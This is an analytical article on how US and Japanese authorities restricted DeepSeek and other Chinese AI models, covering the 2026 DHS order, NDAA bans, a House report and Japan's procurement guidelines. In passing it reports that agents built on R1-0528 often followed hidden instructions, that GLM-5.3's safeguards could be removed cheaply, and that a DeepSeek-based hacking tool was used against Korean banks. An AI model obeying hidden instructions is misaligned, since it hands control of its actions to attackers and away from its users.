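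Virginia's reasons went beyond data collection. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted data transmission, jailbreaks and a failure to block harmful prompts. The last two are weaknesses of the model, so a downloaded copy can have them too. But the order restricts only applications developed by DeepSeek, so a state agency that installed the weights on its own server could fairly argue that the ban doesn't apply.

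In February 2025, members of Congress from both parties proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would have covered the whole executive branch. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes the Senate version, which gives the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application. That version also covers any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek.

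Congress enacted two narrower bans in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual law on defense policy. Neither covers ordinary civilian agencies.

Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* describes the two affiliated companies as the main target and compares the measure with the 2019 ban on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The section also covers AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. So the Pentagon can't use Kimi, Qwen or GLM either, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver,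 for example for scientific research.

Summaries of the ban differ on how it affects contractors. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) states that no contractor may use these tools. The Emerging Technology Observatory and Freshfields limit the ban to work on government contracts. Under that reading, a company that makes aircraft parts for the Air Force could still use Qwen to answer emails from airlines. The narrower reading is probably right, since two of the three summaries support it, but a cautious company may not want to rely on it.

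Section 6604 sets the ban for intelligence agencies, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* lists it as a prohibition on DeepSeek alone. Carahsoft's *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26* adds that the Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to issue removal standards, with limited exceptions for research and national security. Intelligence agencies that belong to the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, presumably also have to follow section 1532 and stop using other Chinese models.

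### The Homeland Security order

Civilian departments such as the Treasury could decide for themselves whether to block DeepSeek until Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered them to. The order appeared in the Federal Register on October 20, 2026, as document 2026-21447. According to Bot Mutiny, the printed copy gives July 24 as the order's release date. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates it to June 26, but TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* also puts it in late July, so July 24 is more likely. On either date, the public learned of the ban months after it took effect.

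Mullin issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on the recommendation of the interdepartmental council that reviews suppliers. The act isn't specific to China, and the first order under it targeted Acronis, a Swiss company. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit appeals court read the act broadly when it upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, an American AI developer, from its supply chain. The same court hears challenges to exclusion orders, so DeepSeek would probably struggle to overturn this one.

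*US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a federal order requires civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Justice Department, to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order also applies to contractors and subcontractors that serve federal agencies. It exempts the agencies' national security systems and their systems for compartmented intelligence.

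An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product needs a "compelling justification", such as a mission-critical function that it couldn't otherwise carry out, and must describe any other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, approves or rejects each request.

Bot Mutiny quotes the order as allowing these requests within 60 days of its issuance. If the 60 days began on July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies presumably received the order directly and could have applied in time, but a contractor that first heard of it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to seek an exception. If the 60 days began with publication, the deadline is December 19.

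Mullin encouraged, but did not require, agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks and flag unusual activity until they finish the removal.

### Does the order cover DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud?

Suppose an American cloud company downloads R1, runs it on servers in Ohio, and sells access to the Treasury. No prompt ever reaches DeepSeek.

The order almost certainly covers this service. R1 is a DeepSeek product wherever it runs, and agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Mullin's wording on third parties makes little sense unless it includes other companies that host the models. The cloud company could argue that "DeepSeek implementations" means only the services that DeepSeek runs itself, but Mullin calls those "DeepSeek-hosted instances" in his account of how DeepSeek collects personal data, so he evidently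 knew that other companies host the models too.

The Treasury could ask for an exception, arguing that the Ohio servers reduce the risk. It would still need a strong reason to prefer R1 over an American model, and a lower price probably wouldn't be enough.

If the same cloud company sells the Treasury only file storage, it can probably keep offering R1 to retailers and banks. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that the standard contract clause forbids a contractor from providing or using a banned product as part of performing the contract. Selling R1 to a retailer isn't part of storing the Treasury's files.

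The order is harder to apply if a programmer at the cloud company used a DeepSeek model to help write the storage software. Woollacott describes the order as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models, which would rule out the storage service even though no DeepSeek model runs in it. A narrower reading would cover only products that contain a DeepSeek model. The contract clause doesn't settle the question. After the Acronis order, the National Law Review pointed out that contractors have to "speculate" about what counts as prohibited use. Many of them may forbid their programmers to use DeepSeek for anything, which would give the order a wider effect than its wording requires.

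Agencies may also have a DeepSeek model without knowing it. DeepSeek built the six small models it released with R1 on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and anyone can retrain and rename them. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, considers such third-party products a major tracking problem for the ban. An agency can quickly block DeepSeek's website, but to find a renamed copy inside a summarizing tool, it has to ask the vendor, who may not know either.

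The order places no such duty on companies and individuals outside government contracts. It does not stop a bank from using R1 through the cloud company, running it on its own servers, or even sending its prompts to DeepSeek.

### Why Homeland Security banned DeepSeek

Most of Mullin's reasons apply to DeepSeek's own service and not to a copy of the weights on an American server.

| Reason given in the order | DeepSeek's own app | Weights on an American cloud |
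|---|---|---|
| Servers are in China, where the state has wide powers to access company systems | Yes | No |
| Sign-up collects personal data and may track users' devices | Yes | No |
| Staff prompts may give China useful intelligence | Yes | No |
| The iPhone app has critical security flaws | Yes | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |

The case against the app is strong, since DeepSeek's own privacy policy confirms where the data goes. The argument for restricting the weights depends on Mullin's claim in the last row, which describes a possibility and cites research on the iPhone app as support. Johnson also notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

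CAISI could have supplied better evidence about the weights. By July 2026 it had evaluated DeepSeek's models twice and found that agents based on R1-0528 often followed hidden instructions. That finding would have supported a ban on the Ohio service as well as on the app. But Bot Mutiny doesn't mention CAISI when it lists sources from the order's footnotes. It names DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report (probably *DeepSeek Unmasked*) and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure.

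CAISI's results may still have influenced the decision. Mullin also reviewed evidence that came with the council's recommendation, and the Commerce Department sits on that council. The phrase "other security vulnerabilities" is broad enough to include agent hijacking. But if the tests had been important to the decision, it would be strange to omit them from the stated reasons and cite a phone app instead.

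The choice of company doesn't follow the test results either. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, as Johnson points out, although Chinese law gives the state the same powers over data held by Moonshot AI or Alibaba. Staff may use GLM-5.3 unless their department forbids it, and CAISI considers that model more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model.

The Commerce Department has put Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the organizations on it. DeepSeek was not on the list in June 2026, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), which reports that officials had also held off on listing more than 100 other entities they considered security risks. Yet DeepSeek's models are banned in civilian agencies, while Zhipu's face no general ban there. The Entity List is meant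 to keep American technology from a company, whereas the order is meant to keep a company's technology out of American offices, so neither is a ranking of which models are most dangerous.

The Chinese government objected to the order as soon as it became public. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues", and said that China would protect its companies' rights. This is a weak answer to the concerns about the app, since in this response she didn't dispute that the data goes to China or that Chinese law gives the state access to it. The objection is stronger against the ban on weights that an American company runs itself, because Mullin gave much less evidence for that ban.

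### The accusation of copying

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of "malicious distillation", which means using American models' output without permission to train their own. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies said in a joint advisory that the companies took billions of tokens from leading American models over millions of exchanges, beginning in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies added that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

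If the companies took 5 billion tokens in 5 million exchanges, for example, each exchange would average 1,000 tokens, roughly one long answer. Developers use trillions of tokens in the first stage of training a large model, so 5 billion is tiny by comparison. But the amounts in the advisory could matter a great deal in the later stages, where a developer teaches the model to reason or to use tools. DeepSeek trained its six small R1 models on only about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The advisory's numbers don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from these exchanges.

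The agencies describe the Chinese government as only "likely" aware of the copying, and they do not say it ordered the copying.

The Homeland Security order doesn't cite the advisory because Mullin issued the order more than six weeks earlier. Distillation harms the American companies whose models the Chinese developers copy, but it doesn't make DeepSeek's app any riskier for a Treasury official. The accusation is therefore a better argument for sanctions against all six companies than for removing one company's software from government computers.

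### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP were more concerned with American businesses, which none of the bans cover unless they work for the government. Their joint report, published on November 20, 2026, has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
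2. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model can compete on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
4. China gives away open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun to make money from it.
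5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behavior and security.

During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, from the food delivery company DoorDash, and from Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. They also held closed meetings with agencies and researchers, received classified briefings, and drew on the September advisory. This is good evidence of why particular companies use Chinese models, but weaker evidence that such use is widespread, because three companies are a small sample and the committees acknowledge in their first finding that the use is hard to track. The report also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

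The chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei's network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen consider AI models harder to deal with, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

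The chairmen are right about tracing, as the Homeland Security order's problem with third-party products shows. The comparison with equipment like Huawei's works less well for replacement. They themselves say that replacing AI models can take months, while removing such equipment takes years. A software company whose product is designed to work with several models may need much less time to replace one.

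The strength of the argument about dependence also varies by model. The chairmen warn that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Neither step would affect a company that already has R1, because the MIT License lets it keep and alter its copy. But the company could lose access to R1's successors, which matters if it expects to upgrade every few months.

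On hacking, the chairmen write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in critical areas. They cite GLM-5.3, which an American developer judged comparable at building exploits to Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and Epoch AI's cyber index still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The stronger part of the warning is that GLM-5.3's weights are public, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. The chairmen estimate that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

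Companies that use Chinese models object to giving them up mainly on practical grounds, and the committees accept much of this objection in their second finding. If there is no American open-weight model at the same price and quality, a company that drops Qwen or Kimi has to pay more or use a worse model. Companies that run the weights themselves also keep their customers' data out of China. Risks such as hijacking and political slant remain, but a slanted answer about the Senkaku islands hardly matters in an app that predicts food delivery times.

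The committees seem to have taken the point about alternatives seriously, since they first recommend building an American alternative. They then recommend finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, and punishing illicit extraction. The last heading covers "durable rules" and work with allies, which together take up about one page of twelve.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in South Korea, a US ally. The Korea Times reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their computers since February 2025. Those blocks may have kept the ministries' documents out of China, but they could not stop an attacker from using the model on his own computer.

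## What did the Japanese government warn about and restrict in 2025?

The Japanese government warned the public that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where it is subject to Chinese law, and asked ministries to seek advice before using the service. It did not ban DeepSeek. The strictest limits came from rules that ministries had agreed on in 2023, which generally prohibit officials from entering confidential information into any chatbot that the public can use just by signing up, including ChatGPT.

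| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| May and September 2023 | Ministries agree on rules for ChatGPT and similar services | Each ministry applies them through its own security rules, which staff must follow |
| February 1, 2025 | Digital Minister Masaaki Taira advises officials to avoid DeepSeek or use it with care | None |
| February 3, 2025 | The PPC, Japan's privacy regulator, publishes information about DeepSeek | None, for users or for DeepSeek |
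| February 6, 2025 | A joint board of senior officials asks government bodies to take advice before deciding on DeepSeek | An administrative request that leaves the decision to each body |

### Taira's speech in Okinawa

The first call for action came on January 31, when Itsunori Onodera, the policy chief of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, said in parliament that people should stop downloading DeepSeek because the chatbot described the Senkaku islands as Chinese. ChatGPT answered the same question by saying the islands can be considered Japanese, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning... "Do Not Use Public Officials"*. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed with Onodera, but his reply stressed the need to develop and use trustworthy AI and did not mention stopping downloads.

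Taira addressed the subject the next day in a lecture in Nago, Okinawa. (Radio Free Asia dates the lecture to January 31, but The Asia Business Daily, citing the Japanese public broadcaster NHK, gives February 1.) He said the issue was whether DeepSeek properly protected personal information, and that the PPC should respond if necessary. Until the concerns were resolved, he said, officials should avoid DeepSeek, or at least be careful with it if they had no alternative.

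Minister Taira's advice therefore allowed officials to use DeepSeek if they took care. He was speaking in a lecture, not issuing an instruction, and planned to alert the ministries separately through the government's cybersecurity center.

Taira focused on personal information, which made DeepSeek a matter for the privacy regulator, and left aside Onodera's complaint about the islands. His concern was also easier to check, because the answer was in DeepSeek's own privacy policy.

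### What the PPC published

The PPC published its notice, "Information on DeepSeek", on February 3. In the English version that Hiroshima University gave its staff and students, the commission notes that DeepSeek's privacy policy, unlike those of other services in Japan, exists only in Chinese and English. The only points it makes about the policy's contents are that DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China and that Chinese law applies to that data.

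MLex's *Japan users warned of DeepSeek's data practices by Japanese privacy regulator* (2025) lists Chinese laws on personal data, data security, cybersecurity and intelligence. The personal data law is meant to protect users, but the intelligence law is the main worry.

NHK reported that the commission thought users should take care. The commission did not find that DeepSeek had broken Japanese privacy law, order the company to do anything, or forbid anyone to use the app. It also did not claim that Chinese officials had read Japanese users' data.

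The two points came from DeepSeek's own policy, so DeepSeek had little basis for disputing them. The version it issued eleven days later fits the commission's summary because it lists a company registered in China as controlling the service.

The notice was most useful to people who read neither English nor Chinese and had accepted the terms without understanding them. They now knew where their data went but still had to judge whether it mattered, which depends on what they type. A recipe request is harmless almost anywhere, but a company's unpublished sales figures or a relative's medical history may not be.

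### The written notice to ministries

On February 6, the joint board of senior officials sent its written notice to government agencies and other public bodies. They were to recognize the risks and ask the cybersecurity center and the Digital Agency for advice before deciding whether to use DeepSeek.

Chief Cabinet Secretary Hayashi, the government's main spokesperson, said the aim was to make sure everyone followed its policy, according to NHK's report *Japanese government agencies warned about generative AI developed by China's Deepseek*. He added that ministries and specialist bodies would keep collecting information on AI problems.

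The Digital Agency lists the notice as a *jimu renraku*, or administrative communication, in its template for ministry rules. This is an ordinary letter in which one government office passes on information or a request to others. Such a letter creates no legal duty, but a ministry would be unwise to ignore one from a board of senior government officials.

The board's notice dropped Taira's advice to refrain from using DeepSeek, so a ministry could follow the notice and still approve DeepSeek for a harmless task after being warned of the risks. But the notice was stricter about procedure, because it required ministries to consult two specialist offices, while Taira had only asked individual officials to be cautious.

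The notice's title refers to "DeepSeek and other" generative AI without naming the other services, so a ministry that wanted to use Alibaba's Qwen also had good reason to ask for advice. NHK mentioned only DeepSeek, but the title's wording is broader than that of the later American order, which names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek.

### The rules that gave the advice its effect

The ministries' agreement on generative AI dates from May 2023, before DeepSeek's first model release to attract wide attention. The Digital Society Promotion Council's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ(第2版)(案)* (2023), a draft of that year's revision, already includes the rule on confidential information. In March 2025, the same joint board (デジタル社会推進会議幹事会) revised the agreement again, mainly to change which officials receive the ministries' reports.

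The agreement's rules depend on how a ministry gets a service, not on which country it comes from. Anyone can sign up for a *standard-terms cloud service* by accepting the provider's terms. A ministry usually can't negotiate special security or data handling for these services, so its staff aren't allowed to enter confidential information. The board put the ordinary version of ChatGPT in this category, and DeepSeek's app clearly fits it too.

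The civil servant with the draft on port security therefore couldn't have pasted it into the public version of ChatGPT or DeepSeek's app, even if the PPC and the board had never mentioned DeepSeek.

Suppose she wants to translate a published press release instead. It contains nothing confidential, but she still needs permission:

1. Her ministry decides in advance which kinds of work staff may do with such services.
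2. She reads the provider's terms, checks that the risk is acceptable, and applies for approval, stating what she wants to do and who will use the service.
3. An authorized official reviews her application and decides.
4. If the official approves it, he or she appoints someone to manage the service and records the decision.

If she skips this and opens the app on her own, she breaks the ministry's rules. The agreement calls such use "shadow IT" and warns that it raises the risk of leaks because the ministry no longer knows who is using what.

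The warnings of February 2025 fitted into this procedure. Officials could now read the privacy regulator's Japanese summary of terms written only in Chinese and English. Before deciding on DeepSeek, they also had to consider the board's request to consult the cybersecurity center and the Digital Agency. Refusing was probably easier, since few people get into trouble for turning down an unfamiliar service when their ministry has another one. In a cautious ministry, the advice could therefore have had much the same effect as a ban.

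The notice also dealt with a gap in the agreement, which doesn't require ministries to report approvals for non-confidential work to the officials who oversee AI across the government. A ministry could have approved DeepSeek for press releases without the cybersecurity center knowing. After February 6, it was supposed to ask the center before approving such use.

#### Personal data

The Digital Agency also warns that a public body may break privacy law if it puts personal information it holds into a prompt and the provider uses that information for anything other than producing the answer. The body must therefore make sure, among other things, that the provider won't train a model on the information.

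DeepSeek's current policy allows the company to train on what users type, so an official who pasted a list of pension applicants into the app could put their ministry in breach of Japanese law. The PPC has not found DeepSeek itself in breach. This legal restriction is much stricter than the February 3 notice, but it applies equally to any chatbot with similar terms.

#### Buying a service under contract

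A ministry that wants to use AI for more sensitive work must arrange its own contract and get a central committee's approval. It must tell users that the service runs on generative AI, decide who is responsible when someone reuses the output, and limit access at first to groups such as its own staff. It must also log prompts and answers, collect feedback from users, and assess the risks of the training data, the likely prompts and the output's effect on society. Members of the public who use the service must know that it is a trial and agree to take part.

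If the committee agrees, the ministry may use the service for some information in the middle of Japan's three grades of confidentiality, but not for the most secret documents.

These conditions don't exclude Chinese models by name. A Japanese cloud company could run R1 for a ministry on servers in Tokyo, and the PPC's two points about DeepSeek's own service would not apply. The ministry might still find the risk assessment difficult, because DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, and an assessment of the effect on society should probably cover what the model writes about the Senkaku islands. The risk assessment is the only part of the 2023 rules that comes close to addressing Onodera's complaint, and each ministry decides how much a slanted answer matters.

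In May 2025, the board (デジタル社会推進会議幹事会) issued a guideline that added binding rules on buying and using generative AI. The Digital Agency's template for ministries also extends the PPC's warning from China to servers in any foreign country, reminding staff that local law applies there and that that country's government may censor or seize the data.

### Why some reports described a ban

Japan had not banned DeepSeek on government-owned devices, although The Korea Times' *Gov't ministries block access to DeepSeek due to security concerns* lists it with Australia, Taiwan and Texas as places that had. The board asked government bodies to consult and decide, but did not require anyone to delete an app or block a website.

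The mistaken report of a ban may have come from Taira's speech. The Korea Times article describes events of February 6, the day the board issued its notice, so its reporters may not have seen the notice yet. The Asia Business Daily had already reported that the Japanese government "requested its public officials to refrain from using DeepSeek", which could easily be mistaken for a ban, although a few lines later it quoted Taira's alternative, to use it cautiously.

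The Japanese government bans the use of DeepSeek's app with confidential information. The same rule covers the public version of ChatGPT, so saying that Japan has banned DeepSeek from government would be as misleading as saying it has banned ChatGPT.

### Companies were stricter than the government

Several large Japanese companies banned or restricted DeepSeek, according to a February 12 report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, summarized in the Asia Business Daily's *Toyota and SoftBank Block DeepSeek as Japanese Companies Ban the AI Model*. Toyota banned DeepSeek over information security. SoftBank, the telecoms and investment group, restricted access within the company and stopped employees from downloading the app to work devices. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries refused permission even when employees asked for it.

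Accounts of the companies' decisions also became simpler as they spread. Bernama's *JAPAN'S TOYOTA, MITSUBISHI, SOFTBANK BAN USE OF DEEPSEEK CHATBOT* (2025) took the story from a Russian agency, which had taken it from Kyodo. The headline uses "ban" for all three companies, but the article describes SoftBank's measures as restrictions on its network and devices. The difference is small here, because SoftBank employees would have found it hard to use DeepSeek at work either way.

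An executive at a materials company told Kyodo that DeepSeek carried risks that the company's Microsoft AI did not. A housing company worried about leaks and about DeepSeek training its models on the company's data. Both companies' concerns about the app were reasonable.

The companies' bans probably depended less on the government's warnings than the timing suggests. Kyodo found that many Japanese companies allowed only particular American AI services and blocked all others, so their rules already excluded DeepSeek before they had heard of it. Under the 2023 agreement, ministry staff also need approval to use any AI service, but they can request it. Employees at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries could not get approval for DeepSeek even if they asked.

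### Universities and local governments

Hiroshima University passed on the government's warnings without adding a ban. Its computer security team copied the main points of the PPC's notice and linked to both that notice and the board's. This message left researchers free to make up their own minds. That makes sense for a university, where some people will want to study DeepSeek's models and others will want to use them on data they shouldn't send to China.

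Prefectures, cities and towns were in a more uncertain position. The 2023 agreement is between ministries, so a town hall needs rules of its own. Many local governments were already using generative AI when R1 came out, as the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2025), in *自治体における生成AI導入状況*, found in a survey of the situation at the end of 2024:

| Local governments | Already using generative AI | Share |
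|---|---|---|
| Prefectures | 41 | 87% |
| Designated cities (the largest cities outside Tokyo) | 18 | 90% |
| Other municipalities | 514 | 30% |

The number of smaller municipalities using generative AI had nearly quadrupled in a year, from 132. But 1,004 local governments had no guideline on it, according to the summary of a 2025 report by the ministry's working group on AI in local government. That is more than half of Japan's roughly 1,790 local governments.

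About 780 local governments had an AI guideline and only 573 had adopted AI, so all of the adopters could have had one. The greater danger was in places that had neither, where an employee could still open a free app on a work computer. For such an employee, the PPC's notice may have been the only official advice on DeepSeek, and it contained no instructions for public offices. The working group recommended that the ministry expand its AI guidebook and offer it as a model for local rules.

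### Taiwan and South Korea went further

Taiwan issued the kind of order that The Korea Times attributed to Japan. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Premier Cho Jung-tai announced on February 3 that no government agency could use DeepSeek, though public universities and research institutions could use it with approval. The government already had a 2019 rule restricting products that endanger national cybersecurity. The rule also covers local agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, explained that the ban applies to DeepSeek's website and app, so it does not rule out using downloaded weights.

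South Korea's first response was as mild as Japan's. On February 4, its interior ministry asked central agencies and 17 regional governments to be careful with generative AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Issues Official Notice Advising Caution in Using DeepSeek*. But the foreign, defense and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek on February 5, and the police and the science and environment ministries did the same on February 6.

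South Korea's privacy regulator, which has the same English name as Japan's, also did much more. It sent DeepSeek questions on January 31 and later recommended that the company suspend its app while making improvements. DeepSeek accepted, and by February 17 the app was gone from South Korean app stores, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also acknowledged that it had given too little thought to the country's privacy laws. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had broken privacy rules when it launched the app, according to *S. Korea* (Lee and Yim, 2025). Because DeepSeek suspended the app on a recommendation, the PPC might have achieved something similar in Japan without using its power to issue orders.

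## What decides whether Chinese models may be used in Japanese government work now?

Whether a ministry may use a Chinese model depends on how confidential the information is, what contract the ministry has with the supplier, where the servers are, and what the national cybersecurity office advises. The government's main rules on generative AI don't ban Chinese models or mention China. A Japanese product built on Chinese weights could therefore be approved, and the ministry might not learn where the weights came from unless it asked.

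| Rule | Does it name China? | Risk it names | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline on buying and using generative AI | No, but it cites the 2025 notice on DeepSeek | A foreign government may censor or seize data on servers in its country | The ministry, after taking advice |
| Agreement on supply-chain risk in IT purchases | No | Harmful functions hidden in products | The ministry, after taking advice |
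| Selection of Japanese models for Gennai, the government's AI platform | No, but only Japanese companies and research institutes can apply | Dependence on foreign AI | The Digital Agency |

The guideline's second edition took effect on September 1, 2026, seven weeks before the American order against DeepSeek appeared in the Federal Register, so it was not a reaction to that order.

### The duty to ask for advice

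On June 12, the joint board of senior officials (デジタル社会推進会議幹事会) approved the second edition of *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (Digital Agency, 2026). The guideline attributes the revision to advances in the technology, new uses, and policy changes in Japan and abroad. The new edition replaces the 2023 agreement on ChatGPT but keeps that agreement's limits on services with standard terms.

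In February 2025, the board only asked government bodies to take advice before deciding on DeepSeek. The guideline is binding and requires them to consider the risks, ask the National Cybersecurity Office for advice and then make an appropriate decision, even if the service is free. They don't have to follow the advice.

Read literally, this duty covers every generative AI service, including ChatGPT. The guideline mentions DeepSeek only in the title of the 2025 notice.

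The idea of asking the cybersecurity office for advice comes from the ministries' 2018 agreement on supply-chain risk, which they must also follow when they buy AI systems. They adopted it during the international dispute over Huawei's network equipment, without naming Huawei or China. Leaving out names lets the government turn down a Chinese product without publicly accusing anyone, but outsiders can't tell from the rules whether the office advises against all Chinese models, only DeepSeek's app, or neither.

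The guideline doesn't cover systems that handle state secrets or other sensitive information about national security and public order, where a Chinese model would worry people most.

### A Japanese product built on Chinese weights

Suppose a company in Osaka downloads Alibaba's Qwen, trains it further on Japanese official documents, and sells the result as a summarizing tool called Minato. The transport ministry wants to run it on servers in Tokyo.

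The earlier draft on port security may be too sensitive for the guideline to cover, so suppose the ministry wants to summarize a draft on port fees instead. This draft is in the middle of Japan's three confidentiality grades.

1. **Contract.** If the ministry just accepts Minato's standard terms, staff generally can't enter the draft. The ministry needs an individual contract with the Osaka company.
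2. **Cloud.** For confidential information, the ministry normally has to choose a cloud service from the lists of ISMAP, the government's security assessment program. The assessment covers the cloud company's AI platform but doesn't have to cover each model on it. A listed platform could offer Minato, or Qwen itself, without anyone having examined the weights for ISMAP.
3. **Risk level.** The ministry's chief AI officer considers whether a mistake could do serious harm, who will use the tool, and whether a person will check its output. Minato is probably low-risk if staff check each summary. If it answers emails without a check, it is high-risk, and the ministry has to report it to an expert advisory board. None of the three questions is about who developed the model.
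4. **Specification.** The ministry uses a checklist of 33 requirements to decide what to demand from suppliers.
5. **Advice.** The ministry follows the supply-chain agreement, asks the cybersecurity office for advice where needed, and makes its decision.

The fourth step is the ministry's best chance of finding out about Qwen, but none of the 33 requirements expressly calls for disclosure of the model a product was built on, though three come close.

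| Requirement | Does it normally apply to Minato? | Would it reveal Qwen? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can state which model it uses, including the version | Yes | Only if the supplier counts Qwen as the model |
| The system limits harmful bias and unfair discrimination | Only if the general public will use it | Possibly |
| Others can verify how the supplier developed the system | Yes | Probably, if the supplier provides full documentation |

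The first requirement, in the checklist's section on avoiding dependence on one supplier, is meant to help the ministry change models later. "Minato 1.0" would be an honest answer to it.

The second requirement seems especially relevant to Chinese models. The checklist suggests that suppliers report whether any law restricts what the model may say on certain subjects, and that they describe the AI rules in the provider's home country as evidence. For DeepSeek's own models, that description would include the Chinese rule that answers must fit "core socialist values". But Minato's provider is in Osaka, so the company could describe Japanese law without mentioning Alibaba. Ministries are also free to ignore the suggestion, which is only an example.

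The guideline separately tells officials to obtain information about a system's model and design, and to try to find out what data it was trained on. An official who does this carefully will probably learn whether the system was built on Qwen. The ministry can also add its own requirements to the checklist, and one sentence would be enough: "Name every model from which you developed this one." I think the board should add that sentence itself. It would place almost no burden on suppliers, and it would be just as useful for finding a model built on American weights with a known flaw.

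For a tool that summarizes port fees, the main worry about Qwen would be hijacking, especially if Minato can send email. The guideline recommends defenses such as checking documents for hidden instructions and limiting what the tool can access. But it sets no pass mark, so officials have no government standard for deciding that a model is too easy to hijack.

The cybersecurity office would be considering an unusual case, because the draft stays in Tokyo and the guideline's warning about foreign servers doesn't apply. The remaining concern is that the weights might contain something harmful, which is very hard to rule out by testing. The rules would allow the ministry to go ahead, but I suspect many officials would rather choose another product than defend this one.

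#### Do such products exist?

Minato is invented, but Japanese companies have released models of this kind. The internet company CyberAgent took one of DeepSeek's small Qwen-based R1 models, trained it further in Japanese, and published the result in January 2025, a week after R1 came out. Later that year the Tokyo AI company ELYZA released its own reasoning model, also developed from Qwen.

Buyers can tell from the names that both companies' models are built on Chinese ones. CyberAgent's is called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Japanese and ELYZA's is called ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B. Another company could choose a name that doesn't reveal the model's origin, such as Minato. These releases show that Japanese developers find Chinese weights useful, but not that any ministry uses the resulting models.

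### What Gennai offers officials

Most officials will probably never go through these steps, because they can use Gennai. The Digital Agency built the platform and first gave it to its own staff of about 1,200 in 2025. That December, Prime Minister Takaichi called for more than 100,000 government staff to have access from May 2026, according to the agency (デジタル庁, 2026). The pilot now covers about 180,000 staff.

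Gennai is not limited to Japanese AI. Usage figures from デジタル庁 (2026) list "Gemini Playground", a search tool named after Google's model, among the ten most popular applications in the 2025 trial. But the government wants to add Japanese models, and its process for choosing them requires more information about a model's origin than the general guideline does.

デジタル庁's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) sets out the conditions for domestic large language models used in Government AI (Gennai). A Japanese company or research institute must have developed the model in Japan. The model must run on the government's cloud and be secure enough to handle information in the middle grade of confidentiality. Applicants also have to state whether they developed the model from scratch or from another language model.

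So the Osaka company would have to disclose that Minato has a base model, although the form doesn't expressly require the model's name. It would also have to argue that a model based on Qwen counts as developed in Japan. Digital Minister Matsumoto showed a preference for models without a foreign base when he announced the process in December 2025. He praised PLaMo Translate, a translation model already chosen for Gennai, for not being built on a foreign model, but he did not make this a condition for other models.

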